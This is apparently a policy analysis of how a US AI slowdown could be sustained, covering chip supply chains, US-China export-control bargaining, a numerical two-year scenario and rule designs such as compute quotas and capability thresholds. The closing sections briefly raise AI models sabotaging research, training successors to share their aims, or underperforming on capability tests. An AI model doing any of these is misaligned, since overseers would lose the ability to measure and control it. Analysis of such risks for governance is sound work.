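The AI supply chain starts with metals. Manufacturers use gallium in chips that convert electric power, germanium in optical fibre, and rare earths (a group of 17 metals) in the magnets of hard drives, cooling fans and chip-making machines. China refines around 90 percent of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all its new gallium. Data centres need so little of either that an AI slowdown would barely affect Chinese refiners' sales. Carmakers and weapons makers need much more, so China can respond to American chip restrictions by cutting off car factories' supply of magnets.

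ASML, a Dutch company, is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the finest patterns on silicon. Its orders would fall some time after a slowdown began, because chipmakers buy machines for factories that open years later. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell these machines to China, largely because the United States asked it not to. If orders for American data centres dried up, Chinese customers would matter more to ASML, and the Dutch government would have less reason to keep blocking the sales.

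TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, including the AI chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design. TSMC would lose a great deal of income in a US slowdown, but Taiwan relies on American weapons and could not threaten Washington. At most, it could slow the $165 billion that TSMC has promised to invest in Arizona. Many Taiwanese also believe that the world's need for their chips helps deter a Chinese attack, so a fall in demand could make them worry about their security.

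AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. South Korea has more room to bargain than Taiwan. In 2025 it promised to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs, and it could hold some of that back. It could also ask for exemptions from the American rules that have stopped its companies from selling this memory to China since December 2024.

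Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn and Quanta then assemble the servers in Taiwan, Mexico and increasingly Texas. They earn thin margins and can switch to other electronics. Their strongest argument against a slowdown would be the American factory jobs. The last links in the chain are the data centres and their power supply, where the losers would include companies that rent out chips and makers of turbines, transformers and cooling equipment. These companies are closest to American politicians, but households that share the grid with data centres would gain.

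### The bargaining of 2025

China's first move in 2025 was a response to tariffs, not chip controls. Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April, and two days later China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. On 9 April the American government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a weakened AI chip designed to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for unsold stock.

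The two governments agreed to cut tariffs in Geneva on 12 May, but Chinese magnet licences came slowly. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week that month because it had run out of magnets. In late May the United States told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which dominate the market for chip-design software, to stop selling it to China without a licence. Negotiators met again in London on 9 and 10 June. China sped up its magnet licences, and in early July the United States dropped the software restriction. On 14 July Nvidia said the government would let it sell the H20 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of the deal over magnets. A month later Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales.

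The second round was faster. The Commerce Department keeps a list of foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a licence. On 29 September it issued its affiliates rule, which extended the restriction to any company at least half owned by listed firms, adding thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China answered with much wider controls on more rare earths, certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. It also claimed authority over goods made elsewhere if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Beijing would judge requests involving advanced chips case by case, which could have affected TSMC and ASML. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff the next day.

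Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and agreed to pause both sets of rules for a year. The American suspension ran from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. On 8 December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for 25 percent of the revenue. By the measure American export rules use, the H200 has nearly seven times the processing power of the H20.

### Why Washington retreated

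Dependence on Chinese minerals best explains the American concessions on chip-design software and the affiliates rule. Each came within weeks after talks over rare earths, and the two governments suspended the affiliates rule and China's October controls together, for the same length of time. Nvidia had little to gain from either concession, since it doesn't sell chip-design software and the affiliates rule mainly hurt other exporters.

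The H20 decision is harder to explain. Lutnick's remark suggests minerals were the reason, but he had an interest in presenting a sale to a rival as a good bargain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump days before the announcement. Huang argued that if Chinese companies could not buy American chips, they would build on Huawei's instead. William Reinsch had made a similar argument about encryption in the 1990s. Nvidia also had a lot at stake, because China had supplied 13 percent of its revenue, about $17 billion, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025.

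Nvidia's lobbying explains the H200 decision better than minerals do, since the truce was already in place and China made no visible concession in return. Congress was also considering the Gain AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Huang has remained close to the administration. He told senators that Trump phoned him twice during a brief absence from his post in 2026, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Still, Nvidia's lobbying had failed to stop the H20 restriction in April 2025, so access to the president was not enough.

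Revenue sharing explains the least. Trump announced the 15 percent share after his government had already agreed to the H20 sales. If Nvidia had sold as much in China as before, the share would have raised about

$17 billion × 0.15 = $2.6 billion a year,

or 0.05 percent of federal revenue. Sales hardly resumed, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. The payments may have mattered more as a way to defend the decision, since they let Trump describe a relaxed security rule as a profitable deal.

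China would probably use its minerals to put pressure on American chip controls rather than on the slowdown itself. If Trump is right that a slowdown gives China the lead, Beijing should want it to continue. Under Amodei's plan, the size of the American lead limits how long a slowdown can last, and the chip controls help to preserve that lead. If Washington relaxed the controls to get China to resume magnet sales, Chinese laboratories would get more chips and close the gap sooner, which would raise S, the security loss. A dispute over magnets could therefore lead the United States to end the slowdown for military reasons a year later.

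### When the truce ran out

The United States and China both extended suspensions of export controls that were due to end in November 2026. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security kept the affiliates rule on hold through 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). China paused its October 2025 controls until the same date (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months, though exporters still need a licence to supply them (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026).

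Trump was due to meet Xi at a summit in Shenzhen later that month while negotiators worked on a lasting trade deal. On 24 November, after the summit, China again extended the suspension of its near-ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States by only two months, until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on supplying American military users with goods with both civilian and military uses remains in force, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) noted. The truce therefore protects car factories better than it protects weapons makers.

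The United States tightened its chip controls anyway. Chinese companies had been getting around them by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. From 19 November, anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 scores 15,824, so the limit is

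12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 chips,

less than 1 percent of the capacity of the Chinese data centre at Horinger. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the remote-access rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led the trade talks with China, so his department presumably judged that the rule would not wreck them. China's extension on metals came five days after the rule took effect. This is some evidence that mineral dependence does not stop every new chip control, although Beijing may be saving its response for the January deadlines.

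Congress may soon provide a harder test. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, which Politico called a significant endorsement, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes three measures:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as strong as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
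- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sold abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines in China, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules.

House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the chip curbs in the defence bill, and the full text was due within days. When the plan surfaced in July, Beijing denounced it as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Presidents usually sign the defence bill in December. If Trump does so this year, China's decision on whether to extend its rare-earth pause will fall within weeks of the new law.

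*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies were still lobbying the White House in September to strip or soften these provisions. In December, at a Senate hearing about chip smuggling and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of fighting Banks's earlier bill and now claiming to support this one. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's complaint that the sales had put national security at risk. Huang conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China. Nvidia also has less to lose than in 2025. It earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter, about 2 percent of its revenue, and has stopped selling the H200 there.

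Writing chip controls into law would help an AI slowdown by protecting the American lead, because the president would have less room to trade the controls for minerals. But the president would also have fewer concessions to offer if China stopped exporting magnets again, and car factories could run out of parts before Congress changed the law.

### Countries that live on AI orders

Foreign suppliers' shares fell further than those of most American technology companies on 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei called for a slowdown. 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), a Chinese news report based on CNBC's coverage, says SK Hynix closed down more than 6 percent, Samsung more than 4 percent and SoftBank, a Japanese group that is one of OpenAI's largest investors, 10 percent. In early European trading, ASML lost more than 4 percent and the German chipmaker Infineon more than 6 percent.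 Siemens Energy and Schneider Electric, which supply electrical equipment to data centres, also fell. Rising oil prices and interest rates would have hurt these shares that day anyway, and Asian markets had closed before Trump called the danger a hoax.

The losses in the wider economy could be much larger abroad than in the United States. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that Neil Shearing, Capital Economics' chief economist, agrees with his colleague Vicky Redwood that an AI pullback would hit Taiwan and South Korea harder. He gave no figure for either, but a rough calculation for Taiwan shows why. If American companies cut AI spending by $100 billion, and three-quarters of that spending goes on imports, as Furman assumes, foreign suppliers would lose $75 billion. If a third of that came from Taiwan, its $25 billion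 loss would equal almost 3 percent of its GDP, while the full $100 billion is about 0.3 percent of US GDP. Taiwan's real loss would be smaller, because its servers contain Korean memory and other imported parts.

These governments have limited ways to fight back, though complaints have worked before. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have made most countries subject to licensing for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allies. But those allies wanted American products that an American company also wanted to sell them. A slowdown that left chip sales legal would give them less to complain about, because they can't demand that OpenAI train a larger model. The new remote-access rule is a better comparison for a limit on chips. It requires licences for sales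 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand but exempts many American-owned data centres, so companies from those countries now have a reason to lobby Washington.

Allies could also weaken a slowdown without openly opposing it. They could let American laboratories train models on their territory, or sell China the machines and memory that American companies stopped buying. South Korea and the Netherlands would be tempted to make those sales if a slowdown came during a recession. According to Faisal, ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year, even under the present controls.

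Suppliers might lose orders even without a national AI slowdown. Capital Economics expects growth in AI investment to weaken in 2027 and investment to fall in 2028. Stephen Brown, its chief economist for North America, thinks that if customers kept buying AI services, projects already under construction would continue and any decline would be spread over time. TSMC would lose fewer orders to a national slowdown that began in 2028 than to one that began now, but Taiwanese and Korean politicians might blame the policy for the entire drop in orders.

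### Chips that companies have already bought

A chip loses value whether anyone uses it or not, because newer ones do the same work with less electricity. Suppose an AI chip and its share of the server cost $40,000 and the owner writes this off evenly over five years. The loss is $8,000 a year. Together with cooling, the chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour a year of electricity costs

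1.4 × 8,760 × $0.08 ≈ $980.

Switching the chip off therefore saves about $1,000 but leaves the other $8,000 unrecovered. An owner who could no longer train on it would do better to rent it out at almost any price above 11 cents an hour, and H100s rented for around $2 an hour in 2025.

A limit on training would leave few chips idle, because laboratories would use them to serve customers instead. The extra supply would lower rental prices. At $2 an hour, a chip in constant use earns about $17,500 a year. At $1 it earns about $8,800, or $7,800 after electricity, which doesn't cover the chip's annual depreciation. Companies that had borrowed to buy chips would push hardest to end the limit, because they could struggle to repay their lenders even with every chip in use. A hyperscaler that buys computing from others might welcome the lower prices.

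A cap on total computing would be harsher, because owners could not move their chips to other work. Thousands of expensive machines would sit visibly idle, as Japan's reactors did after Fukushima, and their owners could cite the growing losses each month when lobbying Congress.

Unlike the security loss, this pressure should shrink over time. After two years of a slowdown, the chips in the example would be worth $24,000 on the owner's books, down from $40,000, so the owner would have less to recover if the slowdown ended. The pressure would be greatest in the first year, especially if companies had ordered heavily just before the limit took effect. Advance notice would reduce it only if companies used the time to cancel orders. They might instead buy more chips, hoping for an early repeal.

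### Scarce memory and electricity

A slowdown would also help some people who pay higher prices because AI uses so many parts and so much power. High-bandwidth memory uses roughly three times as much silicon as the same amount of ordinary memory, so each gigabyte that AI companies did without would let a factory make about three gigabytes for phones and laptops. In December 2025 Micron announced it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand, Crucial, to concentrate on larger customers such as data centres. Phone and computer makers have since had to compete with AI companies for the remaining supply. A slowdown would therefore lower costs for some large American companies, such as Apple and Dell. Samsung would gain a little too, since it buys memory for its own phones.

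Electricity is the more political shortage because customers pay for it through their bills. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, pays power stations in advance to be available when demand peaks. The auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning June 2024 to about $270 for the next year. The grid's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that year's $14.7 billion cost to data centres, including some still only planned.

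Electricity bills would be slow to fall, because PJM sets these prices at auction ahead of time and cancelling a data centre would not change the results. Bills could even rise in some places. If a utility has built a gas plant for a data centre that then leaves, it still has to pay for the plant, and regulators may let it charge its other customers. Several states now reduce this risk by making data centres sign long contracts or pay for capacity they don't use. Some chips were also idle for lack of electricity before any slowdown. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips in stock that it could not plug in.

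If a slowdown made phones cheaper, few people would credit the slowdown. They would notice lower electricity bills more easily, and opposition to data centres has risen so sharply that governors could take credit for cutting bills. But the limits that cost suppliers least would also give households the least relief. If laboratories moved their chips from training to serving customers, SK Hynix would keep more of its orders, and the data centres would still use almost as much power.

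## A two-year US slowdown worked through with numbers

How much a slowdown would cost suppliers depends mostly on whether American companies are allowed to keep buying chips. Suppose Congress imposed a two-year limit starting on 1 January 2027. Under design A, companies would have to stop training stronger models but could still run their existing ones and buy unlimited chips. Under design B, they would also have to stop building data centres and buying chips. Both designs are stricter than the pacing Amodei proposes, because American models would stop improving.

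The numbers below are an illustration, not a forecast. Some come from published estimates and others are guesses. The figure for the fall in share prices is the least certain.

The limit would begin while the economy is growing but investors are worried. The IMF expects American growth of 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027 (Kurtenbach, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, and investors expected the Fed to raise interest rates the following week (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026). OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months, at an annual rate of about $50 billion. AI shares were already falling, so opponents could blame the limit for losses that would have happened without it.

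### Share prices on the first day

This example assumes that American shares lose $3 trillion under design A and $10 trillion under design B. Shares lost about $3 trillion on 5 November, two days after voters passed most of 41 ballot measures on slowing data-centre construction (Gioino 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). A binding national halt should cause larger losses than a scare about state moratoriums, but nobody knows how much larger.

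Spending on data centres and their equipment, at $840 billion a year, is about 2.5 percent of GDP, so GDP is about $33.6 trillion. American companies were worth 226 percent of GDP in January, according to the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026). At that ratio the market is worth about $76 trillion, and the falls are

$3 trillion ÷ $76 trillion ≈ 4 percent in design A,

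$10 trillion ÷ $76 trillion ≈ 13 percent in design B.

A 13 percent fall would take the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 7,297 on 4 December to about 6,300. That is at least 17 percent below its October peak and close to where Redwood expects the market to be by the end of 2027 without any slowdown.

The S&P 500 dropped 3.7 percent on 20 November, putting the market into a correction, which is a fall of more than 10 percent from a recent high (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*). A week later it had recovered about half of the loss (Reuters, 2026, *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week*). A president who waited a week before reacting to a fall might therefore face a smaller problem. But no law had caused the November fall, so the president had nothing to repeal, whereas in design B there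 would be an obvious law to blame by the first afternoon.

The companies that buy chips might not defend the limit for long. On 4 November the power company Vistra fell 14 percent and Vertiv, which makes cooling and power equipment, fell 13 percent, while some of the technology giants that pay for data centres rose. Several of the buyers had also gained on 14 September while chipmakers fell. In November, though, the giants joined the decline a day later. Weak earnings and a rebound in oil prices also hurt shares that day, but a general sell-off can evidently outweigh any benefit these companies see in saving money.

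### Lost income and lost orders

Lower share prices reduce household spending. If households spend 2.7 cents less for each dollar of share value they lose, the rate Chinn used on Econbrowser, the yearly loss is $81 billion in design A and $270 billion in design B. Bivens's *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending* uses 2 cents, which would cut the design B loss to $200 billion. Foreigners own some of the shares, which would reduce the loss in both designs.

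Design B also stops $840 billion a year of investment. If imports make up three-quarters of it, as Furman assumes for the spending above trend, American firms and workers lose

$840 billion × 0.25 = $210 billion a year.

These losses would build up gradually. Assume that households take a year to cut their spending in full, that construction and chip deliveries wind down evenly over six months, and that other construction replaces half the lost domestic investment by the end of the second year. After twelve months, annual income in design B would then be $480 billion lower, or 1.4 percent of GDP, and growth in 2027 would fall from 2.3 to 0.9 percent. In design A, growth that year would be about 2.1 percent.

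The 1.4 percent figure is probably too high because it leaves out the interest-rate cuts the Fed would make in response. Furman's simulated reversal includes those cuts and lowers growth by about half a point in the first year, though it removes only the spending above trend. However, the Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* estimates that AI investment and the stock boom together add more than a percentage point to growth, so removing both would lower growth by roughly that much.

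Neither design counts lost productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI has had a small effect on productivity so far and that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Those firms could spend a two-year slowdown learning to use existing models. But if the next models would have raised productivity a lot, the lost productivity is the largest cost missing from the calculations.

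Design B would affect lenders within months. A one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion, roughly a third of it for buildings and power, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026). A developer who had finished the buildings but could not install chips would have spent about $14 billion and have nothing to rent out. Interest at 7 percent would cost nearly $1 billion a year. Some defaults could come as a surprise because many lease commitments do not yet appear on balance sheets, according to the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026).

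Foreign suppliers would lose the other three-quarters of the investment, about $630 billion a year. Taiwan alone sells the United States roughly $86 billion a year of assembled computer equipment, according to *The Data Center Pause We Need* (Bernstein and Bloom, 2026). That is about a tenth of Taiwan's GDP, although much of the money goes on to makers of memory and other parts. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, so suppliers that lost American orders would have one other big customer, China, and would press Washington to let them sell to it.

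### How soon a rival draws level

Under both designs American progress stops, so the earlier formula for how long a lead lasts simplifies to

t = L / c,

where L is the American lead in months and c is the rival's speed as a fraction of its present speed. After m months the remaining lead is L − c × m. A negative result means that the rival is ahead.

The table uses two starting leads. The first is three months, the gap Raschka measured on a general index in December. The second is seven months, the top of Epoch AI's range for hacking.

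| Starting lead | Rival's pace | Rival draws level | US lead at month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Unchanged | Month 3 | −21 months |
| 3 months | Halved | Month 6 | −9 months |
| 3 months | One quarter | Month 12 | −3 months |
| 7 months | Unchanged | Month 7 | −17 months |
| 7 months | Halved | Month 14 | −5 months |
| 7 months | One quarter | Month 28 | +1 month |

The rival's pace makes more difference than the starting lead. Increasing the lead from three months to seven slightly more than doubles the time the rival needs to catch up, while cutting the rival's pace to a quarter quadruples it. To keep any lead for the full two years, the United States would need the rival's pace to fall below 12.5 percent (3 ÷ 24) with a three-month lead, or 29 percent (7 ÷ 24) with a seven-month lead.

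The row that puts a rival 21 months ahead is too pessimistic, because it assumes the rival keeps its pace after catching up, when it has nobody left to copy. If a rival that started three months behind kept its present pace until month 3 and then slowed to a quarter of it, it would be 21 × 0.25 ≈ 5 months ahead by month 24. The case for an unchanged or faster pace comes from Mozilla, whose doubling times imply that open models improve about 1.4 times as fast as closed ones. But open models achieved that speed while they had better models to learn from.

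Under design A, companies would buy about $500 billion of chips and servers a year, based on estimates from Bernstein and Bloom that these make up 60 percent of the cost of a data centre. When the two-year limit ended, they would own roughly $1 trillion of equipment that companies under design B would not. With it they could catch up with a rival much faster, but they could also train a far stronger model in one jump, which is the kind of step a slowdown is meant to prevent. China makes too few chips of its own to overtake the American stock in two years, even if that stock stopped growing.

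### The timeline and its decision points

The next table compares the pressures. Income and orders are yearly rates at each date. The two figures for the lead are for starting leads of three and seven months, assuming that the rival's pace halves.

| | First day | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share value lost, design A | $3tn | $3tn | $3tn | $3tn | $3tn |
| Share value lost, design B | $10tn | $10tn | $10tn | $10tn | $10tn |
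| Income lost, design A | 0 | $20bn | $41bn | $81bn | $81bn |
| Income lost, design B | 0 | $173bn | $345bn | $480bn | $375bn |
| Foreign orders lost, design A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foreign orders lost, design B | 0 | $315bn | $630bn | $630bn | $630bn |
| US lead in months, both designs | 3 / 7 | 1.5 / 5.5 | 0 / 4 | −3 / 1 | −9 / −5 |

In design B, the government would face its first decision immediately, when the market fell. It could lift the ban on buying chips and keep the ban on training, which would turn design B into design A. In design A, the market would probably not force a decision, because the S&P 500 would still be above its low of 20 November.

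The next decision would come with a Chinese release. On the index Raschka uses, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 368 points and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 337. The best closed models took up to 177 days to climb the 45 points from 323 to 368. At that speed Kimi's successors would need

31 × 177 ÷ 45 ≈ 122 days

to make up 31 points, or about four months, the average gap that Epoch AI finds on its own index. At an unchanged pace, then, a Chinese model could take first place in public rankings around the end of April 2027. American companies could postpone the embarrassment by releasing any finished models they had kept back, which both designs allow.

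California's legislature has to pass a budget by 15 June 2027, in month 6 of the slowdown. Under design B, legislators would have to close the kind of deficit that the state's analysts expect from a crash, and the limit would be the obvious thing to blame. The federal budget year ends on 30 September, in month 9. If the limit relied on inspectors funded by annual spending bills, Congress could weaken it then without voting to repeal it.

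The timing of a cyberattack can't be predicted, but the risk it poses to the slowdown would change over time. If American models have a seven-month lead in hacking and China keeps its current pace, Chinese models would match the best American ones at hacking in about August 2027. A serious attack before then would be easier to blame on criminals or on American models. After that, officials would find it hard to argue that defenders didn't need better models.

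The presidential election on 7 November 2028 falls in month 23. By then the rival would be ahead in five of the six cases in the catch-up table. The economy would be less of a problem than the table suggests. Under design B, growth in 2028 would be about 2.6 percent because other building would replace data centres, and voters tend to notice growth more than the level of income. Data-centre limits are also popular, though construction unions are threatening to withhold support from candidates who would stop the projects, as Bernstein and Bloom write. Design B would be politically harder to reverse because the voters who favour these limits would defend it. A ban on training that leaves construction alone offers those voters little.

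### Which pressure comes first

The three pressures in the holding test, lost income (I), security loss (S) and loss of supply (U), have no common unit, so each needs its own threshold before they can be compared. Here, I is assumed to become serious when share prices fall 10 percent or income falls by 1 percent of GDP ($336 billion), S when the rival catches up, and U when a supplier country is losing orders at a yearly rate of 5 percent of its GDP. These thresholds are arbitrary, and a president who watches the stock market closely would have a lower threshold for I.

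In design A, S crosses its threshold first, between month 3 and month 28. I moves on the first day but never gets near its threshold, and U hardly moves. In design B, I crosses on the first day and U follows at month 3, when Taiwan would have lost half of its $86 billion. S crosses at month 3 at the earliest.

| Assumption | In the example | Changed to | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share loss, design A | $3tn | More than $7.6tn | I crosses on the first day, before S |
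| Share loss, design B | $10tn | $3tn | I never crosses; U comes first, with S level if the lead is 3 months and the rival's pace unchanged |
| Productivity lost, design A | None | 1 percent of GDP a year | I crosses at about month 10, before S if the rival needs a year or more |
| Rival's pace | Unchanged to one quarter | Below 12.5 percent (3-month lead) or 29 percent (7-month lead) | S never crosses within 24 months; design A crosses no threshold |
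| Rival's pace | Unchanged to one quarter | 1.4 times as fast | With a 3-month lead, S crosses at month 2, before U but still after I in design B |
| Share of AI investment imported | 75 percent | 50 percent | None; I is still first in design B and S in design A |

Only the share-price guess can reverse the order in both designs. If investors treated a training ban as the end of the AI boom and sold $8 trillion of shares, design A would face the same first-day crisis as design B. Companies could cause such a sell-off by cancelling chip orders that the law still allowed. Even if they cancelled every order, lost investment and the $3 trillion share loss would together reduce income by only $291 billion, or 0.9 percent of GDP. The market would therefore probably force a decision before the wider economy did.

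## Rules that make a slowdown cheaper and harder to repeal

In the worked example, letting companies keep buying chips was enough to reduce a first-day market crash to a loss the economy could absorb. How long a limit lasts also depends on what companies may do with those chips, who checks that they comply, and who can end the limit. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues proposed four designs for a domestic limit, which they called tentative. They would start with the simplest and move to harder ones as the government learned to run them.

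### Moving chips from training to customers

The simplest design is a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. Like design A in the worked example, a halt would relieve the pressure from lost income and lost supply but not the pressure from a rival catching up. Lifland and colleagues see a halt only as a stopgap.

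Auditors could verify a halt to large training runs fairly easily, because each run uses thousands of connected chips for weeks. Companies could still prepare for the end of the halt by collecting data and designing the next model. A company could also do research through a friendly start-up, which would count as an outside customer while it used the company's model to run AI experiments and passed back the results.

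The second design lets training resume under quotas. A company might have to use 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety work, leaving 5 percent for everything else, including training stronger models. Each extra hour of computing on stronger models would require 14 hours for customers (70 ÷ 5) and five for safety (25 ÷ 5). A company that wanted to train bigger models would need more customers and more chips, which would please its suppliers and lenders.

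A quota limits the share of compute and not the amount. Suppose a company used to spend half its compute on making models stronger. The quota would cut that work to a tenth of its former size, but if the company doubled its chips every year, it would be back where it started in

log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 years.

Better training methods would shorten this further. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to test how fast models are improving, partly with private tests that companies can't train for, and to adjust the quotas.

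The publication rule spares auditors from deciding what counts as safety research, which is often impossible. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it on the ratings, began partly as safety research and helped make ChatGPT a successful product. Auditors would instead check that the company had published the code and outputs from its safety quota, with limited exceptions. A company would gain little by counting commercial research toward the quota if its competitors could read it. Chinese laboratories could read it too, so the exceptions would need careful drafting.

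The customer quota is easier to cheat. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out that compute is a useful measure for regulators because outsiders can verify it, but only once they have settled what to count. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes running a model for outside users from running it inside the laboratory for training, where it may produce millions of answers for the developer to grade and train on. A meter on the chips would record both as inference. A company could also fill its quota by giving away cheap answers or counting a subsidiary as a customer. Auditors would have to see who received the output and whether they paid a normal price.

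### Keeping the newest models out of AI research

Under Lifland and colleagues' third design, an alternative to quotas, companies could train and sell any model but could use it for AI research only from about nine months after it finished training. Companies would lose less income than under a halt because customers would get the newest models at once. The delay would also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

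Amodei's waiting period applies the same idea with a shorter delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Anthropic's 14 days is far less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law, and that Amodei calls the company's own steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. If the best Chinese models trail by four months, American researchers limited to models two or three months old would still have better tools than their Chinese counterparts, but a nine-month wait would leave them with worse ones. A wait shorter than the American lead therefore does little harm to security, though it also slows research less.

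Auditors would have to sample the laboratory's logs and decide which uses counted as AI research. An engineer who uses the newest model to speed up the software that serves customers may speed up training as well. A commenter on the AI Futures Project post added that nobody can say exactly when training ends, because companies keep adjusting their models. A company could declare a model finished early and spend the nine months improving the tools around it. The rule would also have to cover outside customers, or a start-up could use the newest model for AI research that its maker was barred from doing with it.

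### A ceiling on risk

Under the fourth design, companies could do any research as long as outside assessors judged the danger to be below a ceiling. A company with good evidence of safety could go ahead, so the limit would reduce income only when the assessors saw a reason for it. Companies would also have a reason to choose safer methods, even ones that were ten times less efficient. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz was most interested in this design, with a safety quota as a possible complement.

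The ceiling Lifland and colleagues give as an example is 1 percent existential risk a month. If a company stayed exactly at that level for two years, the chance of a catastrophe would be

1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21 percent.

Five companies that each ran this risk independently would reach a combined risk of 45 percent within a year. A usable ceiling would have to be far lower and cover the whole industry. Nobody can measure the risk to within one percentage point, so companies would look for lenient assessors, much as banks before 2008 shopped for favourable credit ratings on the securities they sold. The government could reduce this problem by assigning the assessors itself and paying them from a levy on the companies.

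Amodei's version is easier to check. In September he had also considered limiting the compute that companies spend on stronger models. He now prefers to block any model that passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards, according to Parekh's second post, *AI: Pacing 2.0*. An agency could stop a training run as well as a release. In August the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed a similar rule for AI research, under which the government would encourage companies to shift computing and staff to customers or safety work once research passed a set threshold. Checking a threshold takes only a test result, though a company could still stop training just below it or a model could underperform on the test.

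### Pledges, orders, rules and statutes

Any of these designs could take several legal forms, and the quickest to set up are generally also the quickest to undo.

| Legal form | Time to set up | Who can undo it | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Days | The company | A day |
| Executive order | Days or weeks | The president or a court | A day for the president |
| Agency rule | One to two years | The agency, a court or Congress | A year or more for the agency, unless it stops enforcing the rule |
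| Statute | Days after a disaster, usually years | Congress, normally with the president, or a court | Usually years, unless it expires or allows waivers |

Voluntary pledges have a poor record. In a letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted promises by Anthropic in 2023 and by Meta and OpenAI in 2025 to pause or stop if they could not keep their models safe, and told the companies that the time had come to do so. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, according to Parekh, but no lasting halt followed. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that laboratories commit to speed limits unless this would put them behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. In a close race, almost any laboratory could claim that exception.

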